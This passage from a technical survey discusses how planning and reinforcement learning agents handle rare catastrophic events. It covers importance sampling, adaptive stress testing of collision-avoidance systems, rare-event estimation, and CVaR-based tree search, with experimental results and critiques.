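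Here $V(s)$ is the estimate for the old state, $V(s')$ is the estimate for the new one, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The weight is $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ after a rare event and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$ after an ordinary step. This basic update needs only one ratio because $V(s')$ summarises everything that comes later, whereas IS-DESPOT multiplies the weights along a path. Faster versions of the update, which also pass each correction back to earlier states, multiply the weights too.

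The algorithm also chooses the raised rate. For each state, it keeps a running average $T$ of what rare events contribute to the state's value, and another, $U$, of what ordinary steps contribute. It updates $T$ after a rare event and $U$ after an ordinary step, then recalculates the rate:

$$T \leftarrow (1-\alpha_T)\,T + \alpha_T\,\varepsilon\,(r + \gamma V(s'))$$

$$U \leftarrow (1-\alpha_U)\,U + \alpha_U\,(1-\varepsilon)\,(r + \gamma V(s'))$$

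$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}$$

The rate starts at one half, and fixed limits stop it from reaching 0 or 1. When the hazard is present in the hazard example, the rate settles at 91%, the same as in the best proposal for estimating A's value.

The rule works less well if a rare event can have very different results. If the event brings a gain of 10,000 as often as a loss of 10,000, the two cancel in $T$, and the rate falls to its lower limit. Luo and colleagues' formula avoids this because it also includes the variance.

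Frank and colleagues first tested the algorithm on small random problems with a rare event that had a 1 in 1,000 probability and a reward of about 10,000. Ordinary learning did worse than their method even with 2,300 times as many simulated steps. Their method nearly matched an earlier one that requires knowing and controlling every transition probability in the simulator.

The second test used a telecommunications network linking ten cities with nine cables. Each cable fails about once in four years, and any failure splits the network and brings large penalties for undelivered traffic. The algorithm raised the daily chance of a failure to 0.155, as if each cable failed every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while ordinary learning's estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure. But the algorithm only evaluated a fixed plan for running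 the network and did not search for a better one, such as adding a spare cable.

### Learning to keep a backup

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method so that the agent also improves its policy, its rule for choosing actions. The agent manages a service for a mobile user, such as obstacle detection for a car, by moving it between nearby servers as the user travels. It can keep a backup on a second server, which requires more storage and data transfer but lets the service continue if the first server fails.

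FIRE sets the raised rate the same way, but uses the value of the best next action in place of $V(s')$. Siew and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions on the size of the updates, the agent's estimates converge to those of the best policy for the true failure rate. In a trial with nine servers, the agent learned a value of −15.1 for keeping the backup on a different server from the service, −75.2 for having no backup, and −81.2 for putting the backup on the same server, where one failure would disable both.

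They then ran the trained agents with failures at their natural rate of 1%. The FIRE agent had a lower average cost than agents trained without importance sampling, and a much lower cost when a server failed. In the nine-server trial, it had a higher cost in normal operation because of its backups.

With a failure rate of 1%, an ordinary learner would also see many failures. Siew and colleagues report that the agents trained without importance sampling ended up with a uniform or random policy, which suggests that those agents had not finished learning. The results are therefore better evidence that importance sampling speeds up learning than that ordinary learning would never discover backups.

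Both methods require the designer to list the rare events in advance and know their probabilities. They also assume that the agent's current action doesn't affect whether a rare event happens. In the hazard example, only A can lead to the loss, so the designer would have to treat "has chosen A" as a separate state with its own failure rate. That is harder for a car, whose crash risk varies continuously with speed.

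### Searching for the likeliest failure

If nobody knows which events are dangerous, a program can search for them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, do this by turning MCTS against the system under test. The search controls the disturbances, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft, and tries to find the most probable sequence that makes the system fail. Its reward is

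$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the simulation ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at each earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how far the system was from failing, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among paths that end in failure the search prefers the most likely. The optimism of the exploration bonus is useful here, because an option that might be better than it looks is now one that might bring the system closer to failure.

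Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and issues instructions to climb or descend. The search had no access to the software's internal state, so it controlled the simulation through the seeds of the random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising point and try a different continuation.

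Each new seed still produces a disturbance at its natural probability. The search gains its advantage by building on paths that have come close to failure, so, like splitting, it would not help find the loss in the hazard example.

In 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search was designed to cause a collision, so this result does not estimate the failure rate. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, the search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit increased, while direct simulation found none at any limit tested.

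With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, the system told all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they got closer horizontally without separating vertically. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults.

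Some of the other failures were less realistic. In several, a pilot suddenly flew towards the other aircraft just as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered this even less likely in reality than in their model, because the simulator left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic.

### Estimating how likely failure is

Finding a failure doesn't establish how often the system fails. Direct simulation can estimate that, but Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, calculate that a failure probability of one in a billion would take about 100 billion simulations to estimate with a relative error of 10%. They instead train a neural network to propose disturbances, in rounds:

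1. Simulate the system with disturbances drawn from the current proposal.
2. Select the paths that came closest to failure.
3. Adjust the proposal to make similar disturbances more likely in similar states.
4. Repeat with a stricter standard, until only actual failures count.

The method then weights the samples to estimate the true failure probability. Early rounds need not contain any failures, so the method can learn about a disaster that never appears in ordinary practice runs, provided that near misses lead towards it.

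Corso and colleagues tested this on a controller that balances an upright pendulum against random pushes and fails about twice in 100,000 attempts. Each method had 50,000 simulations, enough for direct simulation to produce about one failure on average. The table gives each method's average error, as a fraction of the true failure probability, when the pushes could be of any size.

| Method | Average relative error |
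|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 1.03 |
| One learned proposal | 0.51 |
| Two learned proposals | 0.10 |
| Four learned proposals | 0.14 |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. A single proposal tended to find only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by about half. When there were two proposals, each specialised in one direction. The reference probability came from 5 million direct simulations. These would contain only about 100 failures, giving the reference an error of about 10%, so the test can't show whether the best method had an error below that.

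Accelerated Policy Evaluation, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, updates its proposal as each simulation unfolds. If $v(s)$ is the estimated probability of failure from state $s$, and disturbance $x$ leads to state $s'$, the new proposal is roughly

$$q(x \mid s) \propto p(x \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}$$

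If a swerve by another car raises the probability of a crash from one in a million to one in a thousand, the simulator makes that swerve a thousand times more frequent. The exact failure probabilities would give the best proposal distribution, but the method has to estimate them as it runs.

In a simulated left turn across another car's path, the true probability of a crash was 1.7 in a million. The method's estimate settled after about 1,000 simulations, when about 75% of its simulations were ending in a crash. Xu and colleagues calculate that direct simulation would need about 1.76 million runs, but that many runs would give only a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Estimating the probability with a relative error of 10% would take about 59 million runs.

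The saving was large, but the estimates were poor. Over five runs they averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. By root-mean-square error, the method did worse than direct simulation, which produced no crashes and so estimated the probability as zero. Relying on that estimate would be far more dangerous, though. The method was more accurate in a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.4%, where it needed 552 simulations instead of about 19,300.

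### Giving the results to a planner

When testing reveals a hazard that the agent had ruled out, the designer can add it to the agent's model so that checking for it has some value. But a search for failures doesn't show how likely the hazard is, and if the designer sets the probability too low, the agent will still skip the check.

Test results can also provide starting states. KataGo's developers, for example, began some training games from positions like those it had lost. Suppose testing shows that action A leads to a dangerous state once in 1,000 times, and that one path in ten from there ends in disaster. If a planner runs 100 ordinary rollouts of A, there is a 99% chance that none will end in disaster. Of 100 rollouts started from the dangerous state, about ten will. Multiplying that one-in-ten rate by 1/1,000 gives the correct overall risk of 1 in 10,000.

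A third option is to use a learned proposal inside the planner, in place of the one that IS-DESPOT learns from ordinary practice runs. However, the best proposal for estimating a failure probability generates only failures, and a planner must also estimate what happens when A goes well. The planner could draw half of its simulated paths from the learned proposal and half from the model, and weight each path by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the mixture. No weight could then exceed 2, so the weights would not keep growing with the length of the path.

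In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) built a planner that uses simulated failures while the car is driving. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of neural network often used to generate images, to produce sensor errors that would cause a simulated car to crash at an intersection. They then compressed the model from 1,000 processing steps to one so that the planner could use it in real time. At each decision, the planner simulates several possible crashes and chooses actions that keep the car as far as possible from where the other vehicle might be. The planner had significantly fewer collisions and delays than the standard driving controller.

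### Failures that testing misses

A failure search can find only what its simulator can produce. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that testers generally choose which features of a scenario to vary without directly using records of real crashes. The search won't find a danger that nobody thought to include, however long it runs. Even within the simulator, a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

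Failures found in simulation also often do not occur in the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a small number of tests on the target system to correct the risks predicted by a simulator, then chooses further tests that are realistic and cover different kinds of failure. In driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. But it learns from failures of the target system itself, so designers could not safely use it this way for disasters such as airliner collisions.

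A system may also have several separate ways to fail, and a search can concentrate on one. Once adaptive stress testing finds a failure, it searches for more probable versions of it and ignores severity, so it may report a likely scrape instead of a rare fatal crash. In Xu and colleagues' left-turn test, a rival method produced many crashes but estimated their probability as almost zero, probably because it had found only some of the ways to crash. When Wang and colleagues trained one model for all four approaches to the intersection, crashes with vehicles from the north dominated the training data and the model missed the others, so they had to train a separate model for each approach.

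*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method meant to sample the full range of failures. Up to 21% of the sensor errors it generated caused a collision. A method that concentrated on the most likely failures could cause collisions at a higher rate, but it would cover fewer kinds of failure.

The results also apply only to the policy that the designers tested. If an agent always chooses A, testing it does not show what could go wrong after B. Once the agent learns of a danger in A and switches to B, it faces risks that nobody has examined. Wang and colleagues' failure samples have a similar limitation, because they come from crashes of the standard controller rather than the planner that replaced it.

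Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, and showed that even a safer policy can fail in new ways. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. But when they searched 2,700 encounters for cases where only ACAS X failed, they found 28 near-collisions from ten different starting situations. The reverse search, for cases where only TCAS failed, found 39 from 22 starting situations.

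Designers can repeat the search after every change. Xu and colleagues also suggest training the agent against the simulated adversary, so that the policy and the tests develop together. However, a similar approach did not protect KataGo from newly trained attackers.

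## Planning for the worst outcomes instead of the average

A designer can make disasters count for more in the agent's choice instead of making them more frequent in simulations. The agent then maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes, up to a given fraction of the total, instead of the average over all outcomes. This makes the agent more cautious about disasters it knows of, but helps much less with disasters it hasn't found.

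### What CVaR measures

In the hazard example, before the agent checks anything, action A has a 0.0005 chance of losing 10,000 and otherwise yields 10. The worst 5% of outcomes contains every loss, and ordinary results make up the rest. Its average is

$$\frac{0.0005 \times (-10{,}000) + 0.0495 \times 10}{0.05} = -90.1$$

An agent that maximises CVaR at the 5% level therefore prefers B, which always yields 0, whereas one that maximises expected utility chooses A, which has an expected utility of 4.995.

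The figure of −90.1 is also A's expected value when the hazard is certain to be present. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses a result that explains why the two match. CVaR at level $t$ equals the lowest expected value that can be reached by changing the probabilities without making any outcome more than $1/t$ times as likely. At the 5% level the limit is 20 times, which is just enough to raise the hazard's probability from 0.05 to 1.

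Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total return of a whole plan. Nested CVaR applies it at each step, starting from the last. Suppose the agent takes A, learns whether the hazard is present, and then either suffers the loss or doesn't. The static value is still −90.1. For the nested value, the last step comes first: if the hazard is present, the worst 5% of results average −1,992. Cases with the hazard are exactly the worst 5% of what the agent could learn, so the nested value of A is also −1,992. Each step can multiply the weight on bad events by 20, so two steps can multiply it by 400.

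Nested CVaR suits tree search because each state needs only one value, whereas under static CVaR the best action can depend on what the agent has already gained or lost. But over a long plan, nested CVaR can make an agent extremely cautious.

### Storing distributions in the search tree

Ordinary MCTS can't maximise CVaR because it keeps only an average for each action. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one action that always returns 5 and another that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, but the worst 10% of results average 5 for the first action and 0 for the second.

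Their two planners, CATSO and PATSO, store a distribution of results for each action. CATSO counts how many results fall near each point on a grid of values. PATSO stores the results themselves and merges the closest ones when it runs out of space. Both planners then work the same way:

1. At each state, the planner draws a random distribution for each action, based on the results stored so far. This is a form of Thompson sampling.
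2. It calculates the CVaR of each draw, adds an exploration bonus of the kind Shah and colleagues proposed, and follows the action with the highest total.
3. The model produces the next state, and the planner continues down the tree.
4. On the way back up, each state passes on one number, the average of its actions' CVaRs, weighted by how often the planner has tried each action.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action whose stored results have the highest CVaR.

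Trinh and colleagues prove that the expected error in estimating the root's nested CVaR shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ rollouts, though rounding to the grid or merging results adds some error. The constant in the bound can be very large because the proof multiplies it by $1/t$ for each step of depth, where $t$ is the CVaR level. At the 5% level, seven steps contribute a factor of about 1.28 billion before discounting. A related bound on the probability of a large error also gets weaker as an action's rarest outcome becomes rarer.

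They compared the planners with UCT and two of its variants on five problems, using 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts per search. The table shows how often the chosen plan ended in what they defined as a catastrophe, averaged over 50 searches with 200 test runs each.

| Problem | Catastrophe | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | Losing 10 | 59.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Driving | The largest delay on a risky road | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0% |
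| Windy shortcut | Falling off a cliff | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Betting | Bankruptcy | 10.6% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Guarded maze | A large penalty from a guard | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% |

The new planners were much safer than UCT except in the driving problem, where CATSO had slightly more catastrophes. But these catastrophes were not rare. The treasure hunt fails 60% of the time, and a risky road causes its largest delay 40% of the time. The wind blows the agent off the cliff only 2% of the time, but even that would almost certainly happen at least once in 300 simulated passes. UCT could easily have sampled these outcomes, and it took the risks because it was maximising the average. Trinh and colleagues also attribute the improvement to keeping information about the tail, "not better exploration".

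### Putting a limit on the worst costs

A designer can also let the agent maximise its average reward while limiting the CVaR of a separate cost, such as damage from crashes. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, do this with a rule that scores action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + b_R - \lambda\big(\hat{C}(s,a) + b_C - B\big)$$

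Here $Q$ is the average reward, $\hat{C}$ is the estimated CVaR of the cost, and $B$ is the remaining cost budget. The terms $b_R$ and $b_C$ shrink as the planner tries the action more often. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the planner penalizes risk. It rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't.

$b_C$ makes a rarely tried action look more dangerous than its results suggest, unlike the bonus in UCT. This is sensible caution about hidden dangers, but it steers rollouts away from the action when the planner could be using them to check whether the danger is real.

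Zhang and colleagues prove that if the estimated CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once each state in the tree has had enough visits. For one cost on a scale from 0 to 1, the number is

$$N \ge \frac{4\ln(2/\delta)}{t^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $t$ is the tail fraction. With an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the worst 10% requires about 148,000 visits to each state, and the worst 1% requires about 14.8 million. They also prove that the total reward lost while searching grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ over $T$ rollouts. That proof treats the rollouts as if they already followed the best policy, a gap much like the one that Shah and colleagues repaired in the original proof for UCT.

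The second planner, W-MCTS, allows for error in the sampled distribution by preparing for the worst case among all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of it. This distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In practice, the planner adds a safety margin proportional to $1/(t\sqrt{N})$ to the estimated cost.

In the published version of that margin, $N$ counts visits to the state, so every action there gets the same margin. This can make the whole state look riskier, but it doesn't directly single out an action the planner has hardly tried. Using each action's own count would single out such actions.

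The first test was a grid with hazardous squares, each with a cost of 1. Ordinary MCTS often crossed them, while both new planners brought the average cost of the worst 10% of journeys below the limit within 2,000 episodes. In four simulated traffic settings, the new planners also did best. On the highway, the figures were:

| Planner | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 10% |
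|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

The higher rewards are puzzling, because limiting costs can't raise the best average reward an agent could achieve. Ordinary MCTS must have been far from the best plan even when judged by average reward alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of risk aversion. High costs were also common in these tests, where a crash had a cost of 1 and ordinary MCTS had an average cost above 0.5.

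### Caring about a disaster and finding it

A planner that runs $n$ forward rollouts estimates CVaR at level $t$ from only the worst $tn$ or so. With 100 rollouts and a level of 5%, it uses the worst five. When the hazard is present, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 rollouts contains the loss. The five worst results are then all 10, and a planner that maximises CVaR takes A, just as an ordinary planner would.

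If the loss does appear once, A's average is −90.1 and its 5% CVaR is −1,992. Both are worse than B's 0, so both planners reject A. With 100 rollouts, the two objectives always lead to the same choice between A and B, and the agent's safety depends entirely on whether the loss appears in those rollouts.

Trinh and colleagues' planners and Zhang and colleagues' planners both draw chance outcomes at the model's own probabilities, so they don't change how often a rare catastrophe appears once they have chosen an action. Their selection rules do change which actions they try, and so can make them try a dangerous action more or less often.

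*Cooperative Trajectory Planning in Uncertain Environments with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Stegmaier, Kurzer and Zöllner, 2022) separates searching from weighing risk more fully. Its driving planner samples possible positions for the surrounding vehicles, runs an ordinary tree search from each, and applies CVaR only when it makes the final choice. The planner produced considerably safer trajectories than a version without risk measures, but its final choice can account only for dangers found during the searches.

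*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that the objective and the sampling are separate problems. A standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst few. In the paper's driving game, a car follows an erratic leader that has a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of its 20 decisions. With batches of 400 episodes and a CVaR level of 1%, the agent learns from only four episodes per batch. This method did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR, the measure it was designed to improve.

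The CeSoR method learns which conditions are dangerous, simulates them more often, and uses importance-sampling weights to correct for the oversampling. It learns from all episodes at first, then gradually narrows to the worst ones. CeSoR reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of drives by 28% compared with the other methods, and avoided the rare accidents that still happened after ordinary training.

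Narrowing gradually to the worst episodes matters because an agent that learns only from those may never learn from its successes. In a maze with a short guarded route and a long safe one, the standard method took the safe route in up to half of its training episodes, but none of these was among the worst 5% it learned from. Simulating the guard more often did not fix this by itself, and gradual narrowing alone led the agent to take the short route. The agent learned to take the safe route only when the two were combined.

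Discarded episodes and neglected successes remain problems, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) proposes a way to learn from all the episodes.

### A planner that changes the odds

Rigter and colleagues change how their tree search samples chance outcomes. They treat planning as a game against an imaginary adversary, who can make bad events more likely within the $1/t$ limit. The planner draws each next state from the altered probabilities. The samples don't need reweighting, because the average under the most harmful permitted change is the CVaR.

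In the hazard example, at the 5% level, an adversary that had learned to favour the loss could make it appear once in 100 rollouts instead of once in 2,000. But the adversary has to learn which events do harm, and the planner needs a model that lists the outcomes and their probabilities. The limit also restricts the benefit, since at the 3% level a one-in-a-million disaster would still appear only about once in 30,000 rollouts.

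Rigter and colleagues tested the planner on two tasks in which the agent was uncertain about the odds. In the first, the agent drove a car and had to choose between roads with different and unknown delays. In the second, it gambled, starting with 10 units and able to make six bets at odds that were probably favourable. The table shows the results of 2,000 trials.

| Task | What the planner maximised | Average of the worst 3% | Average of all trials |
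|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Expected value | 5.56 | 50.16 |
| Driving | CVaR at 20% | 18.91 | 38.33 |
| Driving | CVaR at 3% | 23.51 | 29.56 |
| Betting | Expected value | 0.00 | 59.36 |
| Betting | CVaR at 20% | 0.00 | 46.84 |
| Betting | CVaR at 3% | 9.98 | 10.00 |

The most cautious driver did much better on its worst journeys but gave up about 40% of its average return. The most cautious gambler almost always finished with the 10 units it started with, so it gave up nearly all the gains from betting.

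### Whether to change the goal or the search

These losses are one reason to keep expected utility and correct the search instead. In Trinh and colleagues' treasure problem, the risky branch yields 500 with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise loses 10. It is worth 194 on average, but their planners took a safe reward of 2. Someone who could face this choice only once and couldn't tolerate losing 10 might also take the 2, but a designer whose utilities already reflect how bad the loss is would count the same harm twice by doing so.

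Maximising CVaR can even remove an agent's reason to look for a danger. Checking for the hazard was worth 4.505 to an agent that maximises expected utility, but it is worth nothing at the 5% level of static CVaR. An agent that checks will find the hazard 5% of the time and switch to B, so its worst 5% of outcomes average 0, and it can get the same 0 by taking B without checking. The agent stays safe, but it gives up A in the 95% of cases where A is harmless. At the 10% level the check is worth 5, so whether the agent investigates depends on a setting that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

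Importance sampling, by contrast, doesn't change the agent's preferences, so an agent that uses it to look for the hazard will still accept A when the hazard is absent. It also didn't measurably reduce the reward earned by Luo and colleagues' planner on the task without rare dangers.

The best argument for risk aversion is that the model's probabilities may be wrong, which better sampling can't correct. If the model's probability for A's loss is 0.0005 but the true probability is 0.01, a planner that maximises expected utility will choose A however well it searches. An agent that uses CVaR at the 5% level allows for exactly this twentyfold error and chooses B. Choosing the level is then a judgement about how much the model might underestimate a danger, which is easier to defend than a general preference for caution.

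This protection works by multiplying probabilities, so it can't help with a disaster assigned zero probability. That includes any disaster the model leaves out and, if the planner calculates CVaR from the rollouts alone, any disaster that doesn't appear in them. A safety margin for actions with few rollouts could help in the second case, but it would also penalise harmless actions.

Designers can reduce the loss in average performance from caution by applying it selectively. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one because an agent may need to avoid risk only in some states. Better sampling can also help. When Greenberg and colleagues trained agents to run a computing service with occasional surges in demand, the standard CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR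 kept five and added more during surges, which gave better results in the worst cases and a smaller loss in average performance.
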